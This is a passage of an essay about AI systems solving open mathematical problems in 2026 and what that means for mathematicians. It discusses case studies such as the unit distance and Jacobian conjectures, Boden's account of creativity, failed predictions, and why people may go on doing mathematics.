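After OpenAI's announcement, Tao extended the argument from one problem to open problems in general. He wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on 9 September, that good, fruitful problems were being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and might become scarce. He added that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its full potential. Mathematicians might therefore stop sharing promising directions, reversing centuries of open science.

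Good problems would be scarce, and they take time to develop. When able mathematicians have worked on a question for 30 years, a newcomer can learn from their failures where the known methods stop working. A new question has no such history. AI could speed up part of this process, since a problem that the best models fail to solve in a day is probably not easy. But mathematicians would learn little about what ideas are missing unless somebody studied the failed attempts.

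Mining open problems is also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the procedure with some sarcasm as finding a nice open problem that a respected mathematician has publicised, giving a model the link and a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. Anderson calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". The paper's title alludes to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations hide because anyone who reveals their position invites attack.

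Bloom hoped that modern techniques could clear up many of the more obscure Erdős problems on his list and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of people's knowledge. Quanta Magazine reports that the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it. But AI can solve more than the obscure problems. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

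Tao has proposed labelling some problems "analysis-required", by which he probably means that a solution should include an explanation of how and why it works, as well as a correct proof. According to the Simons Foundation, he had said in his July lecture that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". Left to Solve, by contrast, uses only a proof checker to decide whether an agent's answer counts.

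With such a label, companies and students would at least know what the person who posed a problem wants. The label would not bind anyone, and mathematicians would have to agree on when an analysis is good enough. A company could have its model write the analysis. If the result taught people something, Tao would get most of what he wants, though perhaps not the training that students get from doing the analysis themselves.

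Some mathematicians object to the mining itself. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In response, Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. Another fair reply is that publishing an open problem has always been a way of asking for a solution, although those who did so expected a colleague to solve it.

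### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of how fast the stock of open problems is shrinking. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved. In the six months before the analysis, 32 were resolved, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. At this pace the other 68 would be resolved in about 13 months, but the pace won't stay constant if AI has solved the easier ones first.

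The evidence now suggests that AI does more than refute false conjectures. In September the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers praised OpenAI's ten solved problems of the summer as extraordinarily impressive, but pointed out that the famous results among them were counterexamples rather than theorems, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. That was a reasonable reservation about ten problems, but two later analyses found that counterexamples are a minority of AI's results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems of the October release, or 21 per cent. djbinder finds that they make up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

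The count is limited evidence about fruitful questions. Papers mention a problem often if it is old, has a convenient name or serves as an assumption in other theorems. A promising question from 2024 would hardly appear on such a list. Companies also choose famous problems because solving them brings publicity, so the rest of mathematics is probably running out of open problems more slowly. People contributed a good deal to some of the 32 results, including the Riemann hypothesis.

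Above all, the count includes only the problems that get solved, not the new ones that their answers usually raise. Now that mathematicians know some smooth flow blows up without a force, they can ask whether such flows are common or nearly every flow stays smooth. Tao's word "non-renewable" is justified only if new questions of this quality arise more slowly than AI solves the old ones. To find out, someone would have to record the questions that appear in papers now and check in ten years which ones other people took up.

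djbinder compares the situation with Go, where professionals can keep playing one another however strong the machines become. A theorem stays proved. People can start a new game of Go tomorrow, but they can't make the Riemann hypothesis open again, so mathematicians who want open problems will need new ones.

### AI systems that pose questions

Computers have proposed conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which calculated numerical features of graphs (points joined by lines) and suggested inequalities between them. The program kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in its memory and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a sharper bound than all earlier conjectures. It proposed, for example, that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two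 joined by a line. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Graffiti could produce a question worth a mathematician's time, but Fajtlowicz had chosen which features it calculated and the rule for keeping inequalities.

Language models can do the same with fewer instructions. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma of Stanford University trained a model both to invent statements in Lean and to try to prove them. In its first role, the model learned to produce statements that it could barely prove in its second. After this training, it proved about twice as many problems in a standard collection as the best earlier method. The invented statements were good exercises for the prover, but that doesn't necessarily make them interesting to mathematicians.

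In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It matched the best known constructions in most cases and improved on several. Sometimes it went from a few solved cases to a formula for all cases, which amounts to making a conjecture. People still chose the problems and decided what the score should reward.

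People have begun using AI to judge questions as well. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used language models to compare pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273 by how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field and how far it reaches into others. ProofAtlas does not present the list as an expert consensus. OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, according to Leech and colleagues. However, the ranking also took fame into account, and the models had been trained on what people had written about the problems. A model can rank Fermat's Last Theorem highly today by repeating what historians say about it. It would be more impressive if a model trained only on texts from 1816 or earlier did so, because Gauss wrote that year that the theorem held little interest for him.

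Nobody has reported an AI system that set a research programme other people then followed. François Charton, who develops AI for mathematics at the company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now", and he expected such breakthroughs to depend on mathematicians for some time. Bloom said in the same article that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics. These are informed opinions, but they predate the summer, and the October results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

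### Whether the division of labour can last

Gowers has predicted that AI may surpass people at posing problems and making definitions too. He has also expressed reservations about AI in his remarks about counterexamples. Haggstrom mentions that Gowers had run his own experiment with AI and announced the outcome in May.

These skills will probably take AI longer to learn, because developers can train a model on proofs that Lean checks immediately, while experts may disagree for 50 years before they recognize that a question was fruitful. But AI could shorten the wait. A system that can prove hundreds of theorems in a day could work out what follows from a question and whether the results connect with other mathematics. A good definition makes many proofs shorter, which a computer can measure in a large Lean library. Neither test captures everything mathematicians mean by taste, but an imperfect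 measure may be enough to train a model that chooses questions and definitions better than most people do.

The division could also fail because people who leave all the solving to AI may become worse at asking questions, even if AI never learns to ask them well. Asking well depends on understanding, as Cohn argues, and mathematicians get much of their understanding by trying to solve problems. Anderson describes the usual routine as working through examples, guessing at lemmas, finding out why they are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". Kummer found his ideal numbers this way, by studying a factorisation that didn't behave as expected. Mathematicians could preserve their ability to ask good questions by continuing to solve problems for practice, as students already do with exercises whose answers are in the back of the book.

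The division of labour is therefore probably temporary. It describes 2026 fairly well, when people still chose nearly all the questions that mattered, but it rests mostly on things AI hasn't yet been shown to do, and such gaps have been closing within months. Five days after AFP published his remark about formulating questions, Auffinger (2026) admitted in *Open problems, open mathematics* that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years or even three months. People can keep the right to say what they themselves want to understand for as long as they like. They don't have to be better than AI at anything to do that, so it gives a university no particular reason to employ them.

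## Whether AI's mathematics is creative

Some mathematicians accept that AI can find proofs but deny that it creates anything. They think it only recombines ideas that people had already published. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as creative, and the word is vague enough that either side could choose a definition that supports its view.

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who studied minds and computers, offered a testable definition of creativity in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*. She calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes three ways of reaching such an idea.

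People can combine familiar ideas, as Euler did in 1737 when he brought infinite sums into the study of whole numbers and found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. Euler showed that it equals a product with one factor for each prime, and that product would be finite if there were only finitely many primes.

People can also explore a framework whose rules are already fixed. In the 1970s Marjorie Rice, an amateur in San Diego, found four new types of five-sided tile that cover the plane without gaps. Mathematicians already knew what conditions such a tile had to meet, but nobody had searched as carefully as she did.

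Finally, people can change the framework. Around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky gave up Euclid's assumption that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. In their geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than the 180 degrees required in Euclid's.

On this scheme, an AI that "only recombines" is still creative in the first sense and perhaps the second, but not the third. One can test this on a particular result by asking whether the idea was already in the literature, whether it surprised experts and whether other people have used it since.

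Creativity in a proof is different from taste, which is judgement about which questions, definitions and methods are worth pursuing. A mathematician may find brilliant solutions to every problem a colleague gives her but never choose an interesting problem herself. People chose the problems in the three results below, so these results test AI's taste only in its choice of methods.

### The unit distance conjecture

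Suppose someone places n points in the plane and counts the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, each inner point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those 12 points one unit away, which gives almost 6n pairs.

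With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture. It showed how to build sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains individual verdicts from nine mathematicians and their simplified proof, in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine, Will Sawin, soon raised δ to 0.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3), so nobody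 knows how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, and the way these numbers multiply explains why some distances occur so often. Number theorists know of many larger number systems of this kind, which need more coordinates. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one such system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one chooses, so there seems to be no reason to try complicated ones.

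The model instead kept the region at a fixed size and let the number of coordinates grow. The construction needed many steps between points, each changing every coordinate by exactly one unit. Each additional coordinate multiplies the number of points by at most a fixed factor, and it multiplies the average number of steps available at a point by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. The average number of steps per point therefore grows like a fixed power of the number of points. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point then places the set in the plane, where the points remain distinct and the steps still have length 1.

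Suitable number systems come from a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Mathematicians had already used these systems to build codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions, where it is natural to take many coordinates, but had not used them for points in a plane.

The nine experts disagree about how original the AI's proof was. Arul Shankar calls it very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concludes that AI models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was somewhat less surprised once he saw that the construction was, in hindsight, a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier and spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But she adds that without the AI's claim, nobody had a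 particular reason to bring them together.

Jacob Tsimerman's view is useful because he had tried to build a counterexample from number systems himself. He had thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

To make the dispute more precise, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. "Look for a counterexample" is a short hint, but a valuable one here because nearly everyone believed Erdős. Another hint would be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances. The measure is informal,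 but it treats originality as a matter of degree, which suits this case better than arguing over whether the proof is original.

In Boden's terms, the proof combines plane geometry with algebraic number theory. The model also showed some taste in choosing a method. Shankar read its recorded reasoning and found that most of it went into building a counterexample, although the conjecture was generally believed to be true. The idea has also been valuable, since people adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

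### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. To measure the size of such a set, mathematicians add up 1/(a log a) over all its members a. The total for the primes is about 1.637, the largest for any primitive set. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is large, the total cannot be much more than 1. The best proven bound was about 1.399.

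In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet gone to university, gave the problem to ChatGPT, which found a proof. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a random walk. The walk starts at a number n and repeatedly divides by a prime or a power of a prime, choosing each power of p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for instance, it can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12, or about 28, 28 and 44 per cent. These add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

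Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable starting point, the chance of passing through a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a), and the conjecture follows.

The fact that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is in every textbook on prime numbers, but people had missed that they could use it in this way. Much of the earlier work amounted to always dividing by the largest prime factor, which involves no randomness. Alexeev and colleagues think the better method had gone unnoticed since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

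Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved the 1.399 bound and co-wrote the paper, compared the discovery to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes both him and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the result only "reasonably interesting" but rated it above AI's earlier solutions of Erdős problems.

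The method has been more valuable than the answer. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of a conjecture that specialists regarded as unifying the area. The method also gave a much shorter proof that the primes have the largest total. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods, with the same AI model, on another Erdős problem.

People did much of this work. ChatGPT produced the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures by itself, but according to Castelvecchi, Tao said the model's solution made the link to probability only implicitly. The human authors recognised the general method, named it and wrote the final proofs.

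### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first reverses this map. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point.

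The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole thing. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

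The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the three points in a few minutes. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions but is still open in two.

Finding such a map is far harder than checking it. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a counting argument in which 1,329 coefficients must vanish for the determinant to be constant. Three general polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

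An explanation of the counterexample came within days. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic factor in three ways, one for each choice of the linear factor's root. The map that multiplies the two factors together therefore sends three inputs to the same output. If the linear factor's root is kept apart from the other two, small changes to the factors can't mix it up with them, so the map is still reversible near each input. The counterexample is a disguised three-dimensional slice of this map, though Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the right slice is equivalent to ordinary space.

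Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know whether Claude used this idea. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, says it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map. He shows how one could find essentially the same map with elementary algebra by making the simplest choice at each step, but he chose his starting polynomial after studying the third line of Alpöge's map. His paper therefore shows that a person could have found the counterexample, but not that anyone was about to.

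Experts outside the company again differed. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought this was probably the biggest conjecture AI had yet played a significant role in settling, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reported that Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University called it "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect AI to be able to do.

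In Boden's terms this is exploration, since the rules for polynomial maps were fixed long ago. It is harder to say how creative the exploration was. Claude may have had the beautiful idea of using the connection with factoring cubics, or it may have searched well, trying a great many well-chosen families of polynomials until one worked. The published formula would be the same either way. Mathematicians have made good use of it. An infinite family of further counterexamples appeared the day after the announcement, and Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, later constructed examples in four and five dimensions.

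### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Two of these three results refute a conjecture, which many mathematicians find less impressive than proving one. Gowers at first misunderstood the news about the unit distance problem and thought AI had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he was greatly relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea.

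A refutation may also teach people less than a proof. Bloom points out that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have introduced powerful new geometric tools, but the counterexample did not. Blumberg says that mathematicians cared about the Jacobian conjecture because they hoped to learn something from its solution.

But the word "counterexample" describes the logical form of a result and reveals little about the ideas behind it. The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post. The unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of point sets that requires a proof using advanced number theory, and the September proof of blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations is about 165 pages long. Nobody could have found either of these last two results by luck alone.

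AI has also proved many general statements, such as Problem 1196, which covers every primitive set, and the Riemann hypothesis, which covers infinitely many zeros. Only about a fifth of AI's results are counterexamples, according to the counts of solved problems. In August, before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Claude first tried 650 ideas that failed, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

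A related objection, that AI answers only well-posed questions, is stronger, because people posed all the famous problems that AI has solved. The result on zeros is a partial exception. The AI was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic describes the new bound as an unintended by-product. Mathematicians often make progress this way, by noticing that a failed attempt proves something else.

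Litt, who was also one of the nine commentators on unit distances, cautions that the best autonomous results up to May came from running models through whole lists of problems. He thinks well-known open problems rarely have short, clever solutions, and in his own field of algebraic geometry many people work on long programmes that need new theory. He expected AI to affect those areas before long too. Wood similarly notes that the published successes don't show how often AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

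### New theories and definitions

The strongest evidence of Boden's third kind of creativity would be a new concept that changes what mathematicians can ask, as Kummer's ideal numbers did. An August essay on Schneier on Security argued that nobody had seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. It sorted AI's achievements into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. It counted choosing a promising direction as a form of creativity, but argued that current models were weak at building deep and sustained theory.

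The random walk from problem 1196 is the best candidate for a counterexample to that claim. It is now called the von Mangoldt chain, after a standard function in number theory, and people have used it to solve several problems. But the people who studied the AI's proofs supplied the name and the general formal definition, and the chain is a tool within an existing theory, closer to a good lemma than to a new framework like non-Euclidean geometry.

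The code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may include definitions that number theorists will still use in 50 years, or it may be only a very long series of known manoeuvres. People can't tell which until they understand it.

A good definition can be hard to recognise because the theorems that follow from it may look easy, as happened with the definitions in Bessis's preprint. If an AI system produced such definitions, a reader who judged the paper by the difficulty of its proofs would miss its creativity. A fairer test would be to list the new definitions in AI-written papers and count how many of them other mathematicians use over the next few years.

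There is no obvious reason AI couldn't produce such definitions. Gowers expects it to, and even the August essay, which stressed AI's weakness at theory, predicted that AI would overcome it "sooner rather than later".

### What sceptics expected

Doubts about AI's mathematical abilities have often proved wrong over the past two years. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them, and Tao expected the problems to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. The next month OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, although the released version scored only about 10 per cent in Epoch's own test.

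In 2025 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked whether any AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they didn't already know. "And the answer is no", he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. Sébastien Bubeck told Castelvecchi that a year earlier some people had thought language models might never get beyond their training data.

By 2026 the doubts were mostly about the length and importance of proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi in May that a 100-page proof was beyond AI's capabilities. In July, Buzzard still considered a delicate 150-page proof out of reach, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

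| When | What AI could not do, according to the source | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Tell mathematicians anything interesting and new (Buzzard, in Live Science) | The unit distance counterexample, May 2026 |
| May 2026 | Write a proof of 100 pages (Luong, in Castelvecchi) | A paper of nearly 100 pages on the six-dimensional sphere, written with Claude, August 2026 |
| July 2026 | Write a delicate 150-page proof (Buzzard, in Roytburg) | The Navier-Stokes proof of about 165 pages, September 2026 |
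| August 2026 | Solve a Millennium Prize Problem (The Decoder) | The same proof, a few weeks later |

Most of these statements were correct at the time. Luong even said his team was working towards longer proofs. The mistake was to expect a limit of existing models to last for the next few years, when it lasted only a few months.

Enthusiasts underestimated the pace as well. In the same Live Science article, Tao suggested that in 20 or 30 years people might be able to submit a typical present-day research problem and automatically get a paper back. OpenAI's October manuscripts, most of them from a single prompt, came about a year later. Anthropic said in August that it did not expect the techniques behind its result on zeros to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later. Anthropic may have been right about the techniques, since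 nobody has yet explained how the proof works.

This record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust any argument that people are safe because AI can't yet do something, but it is weaker evidence that AI will master everything that remains. The failed predictions were all about finding or writing proofs, where a clear result could show that the sceptic was wrong. No result can show as clearly whether a definition is deep or a theory is worth developing. People who say that AI cannot build theories may therefore keep that view for longer than those who said it could not write long proofs, and for a while it will be hard to tell whether they are right.

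## Why people might go on doing mathematics

The sceptics may also be wrong about theories and definitions, and AI may become better than people at every part of mathematics. Steven Strogatz raised this possibility with a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 26 July 2026, in a live podcast that Quanta Magazine transcribed. He expected AI to ask questions that people find interesting, and to explain mathematics better than Martin Gardner, a much-loved popular writer on the subject. He asked the panel, "Will it still be fun for us to do math?"

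Whether mathematics is fun is a separate question from whether anyone will pay for it. Most people who sing in choirs do so for pleasure, and many pay a fee to belong. Someone might enjoy mathematics enough to do it every evening, but that alone may not give a university a reason to employ her.

### Doing mathematics without being the best at it

Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, the president of the American Mathematical Society, was reluctant to suppose that AI will outdo people at everything. He thinks discussions of such a world are rarely useful because nobody defines the terms. He said AI can improve at any task for which it has enough examples, whereas universities train students for situations unlike any they have seen. He offered to bet $20 that AI would not write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years.

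Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, accepted the supposition for the sake of argument. In graduate school he had met people much better at mathematics than he was, and he thought he would never be as good, but he was still happy to spend his life on such a beautiful subject. Nearly every mathematician could give the same answer, because nearly all of them know of somebody who could do their work better, and most have carried on anyway.

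But Venkatesh's gifted classmates had limited time, so they left plenty of questions for him, whereas AI might leave none. People would then have to enjoy finding out for themselves what was already known. Janna Levin, the physicist who hosted the panel with Strogatz, once had to work out a black hole solution of Einstein's equations that others had found long before, and she called it a great moment in her life. Vakil said that someone wandering through the woods on an island can be delighted to discover a lake even if a drone could have found it.

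Romain Speciel, a doctoral student at Stanford, used a similar image in The Almanac (2026). Getting a solution from OpenAI feels to him like teleporting to the top of a mountain, when the point was to enjoy the hike. Sinclair (2026), in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, asks for even less effort. He regards free inquiry as a good in itself, whether or not it leads to discoveries or builds character, so a person needs no excuse for thinking about a question for ten minutes, asking a machine for the answer and then losing interest.

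The mathematical physicist Baez (2026) quotes Matilde Marcolli, who sees mathematics as a language for making sense of reality and as a form of self-expression, like the arts. On this view, it hardly matters that AI can solve problems. Baez says he has never tried to prove famous conjectures. He thinks about things that don't quite make sense until he has a picture that does. He rediscovers known results more often than he finds new ones, and is happy either way.

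This is fairly good evidence that enjoyment can survive, since Baez worked like this long before AI gave him a reason to. But he has also made discoveries of his own, and someone just starting out may find it harder to be content with rediscovery.

### Hampshire's "spiritual crisis"

In the summer of 2026, after AI had refuted several long-standing conjectures, a doctoral student at the University of Victoria wrote that he was suffering "a profound spiritual crisis". Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* calls his post probably the most evocative and most widely read expression of mathematicians' despair. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire acknowledges that people can still learn mathematics, teach it, judge what AI produces and write proofs for fun, but he thinks none of these usual consolations addresses the real loss, which is discovery. He sees discovery as one of the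 ways in which people have encountered the divine.

His argument also makes rediscovery less comforting. Learning an old theorem moves him because another person once found it, and the reader is in effect talking with that person, who may be long dead. Levin was following someone else's footsteps when she worked through the black hole equations, but a student who works through an AI's theorem has no person to follow. The loss is limited, though, because people found almost all the mathematics that existed before 2026, and nobody could learn all of it in a lifetime.

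Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that contains every possible book. Hampshire asks whether authors would go on writing if it existed. He suspects they would, but wonders why anyone would subject them to that. He then imagines an author who is allowed to comment on other people's books but forbidden to write another. AI resembles only the first case, because nobody is forbidding mathematicians to prove theorems.

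Still, mathematicians have more to lose from such a library than novelists do. Readers may want two different novels about the same divorce, but a second proof of a theorem establishes the same fact as the first, and the profession has mostly honoured whoever proved it first.

Archer (2026) replied to Hampshire in the online magazine UnHerd. People still enjoy playing Bach themselves even though a machine can do it, and Archer expects the same of algebra. He anticipated that Hampshire might answer, "You're talking about a hobby." That objection is fair, because Hampshire wanted discovery to be his life's work, and Archer's example shows only that an activity can stay enjoyable.

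Hampshire says he is describing what the worst case would do to the human heart, not making a forecast, so the fact that AI can't yet build theories doesn't refute him. His essay and Baez's remarks are each one person's testimony. Together they suggest that the answer to Strogatz's question will depend on what each mathematician enjoyed about mathematics in the first place.

### Understanding as a good in itself

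Understanding a result, unlike discovering it, is still possible after someone else has done it first. Goldreich, in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, says that whether AI can prove theorems better than mathematicians is the wrong question, and that what matters is what humans can understand. If Thurston was right that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding, an AI system could help them but could not understand mathematics for them.

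Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, also on the July panel, explains this to students by comparing AI to a forklift. Someone who needs to get heavy pallets onto a truck should use one. Someone learning to drive a forklift may move pallets that don't need moving. But nobody should take a forklift to the gym to lift the weights. A student who gives her exercises to AI makes the same mistake, because nobody needs the answers and she loses the practice.

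Strogatz has never liked the common defence that school geometry is worth learning because it trains the mind, which makes it sound like calisthenics. He thinks it is worth learning because it is magnificent, just as people play football because it is a beautiful game and not only to exercise their legs. If AI takes over most jobs that need a trained mind, the case for mental exercise would weaken, but geometry's beauty would still be a reason to learn it.

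In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He argues that people can still deepen their understanding, even as interesting new mathematics depends on it less and less. In a talk a few weeks earlier, he had described a gloomier future in which badly designed institutions cause human understanding to stall. He considers that future plausible if academic mathematics does not adapt.

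Wanting to understand mathematics is still a reason to do it even if AI is better at everything, but it is a weaker reason to do research. If AI could explain any theorem clearly, someone who wanted to understand number theory might do better to read and ask questions than to spend three years on an open problem. Some people would still need to struggle with a problem before they understood it, but mathematicians' work would become more like that of a good student.

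### Chess and Go after the machines won

Buckmaster's phrase "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" suggests a hopeful comparison, because chess did well after Garry Kasparov lost in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, when any phone could already run a program stronger than the world champion. Many of those accounts are idle, but Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) is right that chess is "actually thriving".

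The boom in playing chess evidently did not increase the main prize for its best players. The two players in the 1990 world championship shared about $3 million, while those in 2024 shared $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. Quarrels over the title probably contributed more to this decline than computers did.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, there would be an opponent nobody could defeat. Other professionals learned from Go programs. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and three colleagues published a study that used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that professionals played significantly better, and tried new moves more often, after AI had overtaken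 them. This supports Litt's hope that people can improve at something even when it no longer depends on them.

Chess survived partly because its organisers ban computers during play, so a game still shows which of two people plays better. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, the best players now draw nearly every game. Mathematicians could hold contests without AI, like school olympiads, but that would not stop people from using AI to solve open problems.

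Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, says that for a long time she had the ideal job. Borrowing a term from sport, she writes in *Slow Maths* that "doping" has become a major issue in mathematics and that some institutions provide unlimited access to it. Doping matters only in a competition, and she blames mathematicians for turning their subject into one. They made heroes of colleagues who published a great deal and gave ever larger prizes to a few people.

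Chess and mathematics are also funded differently. Professional chess depends on spectators, sponsors and amateurs who pay to play or take lessons. Very few people would pay to watch mathematicians work, and most mathematicians earn their living from teaching and public research funding. So although the history of chess is good evidence that people will go on doing mathematics for pleasure, it is much weaker evidence about whether taxpayers will support them.

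### The argument of "After Math"

De Toffoli and Duede do not want mathematicians to rely on the example of chess, though they see something right in the advice to "keep playing". Following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, they distinguish the aim of a game from the purpose of playing it. People playing Twister try to win, but that is hardly why they play, and a Go player can achieve something in a game she loses. De Toffoli and Duede still call the advice an unnecessary retreat for mathematics, because mathematics is not a game and AI has not won it.

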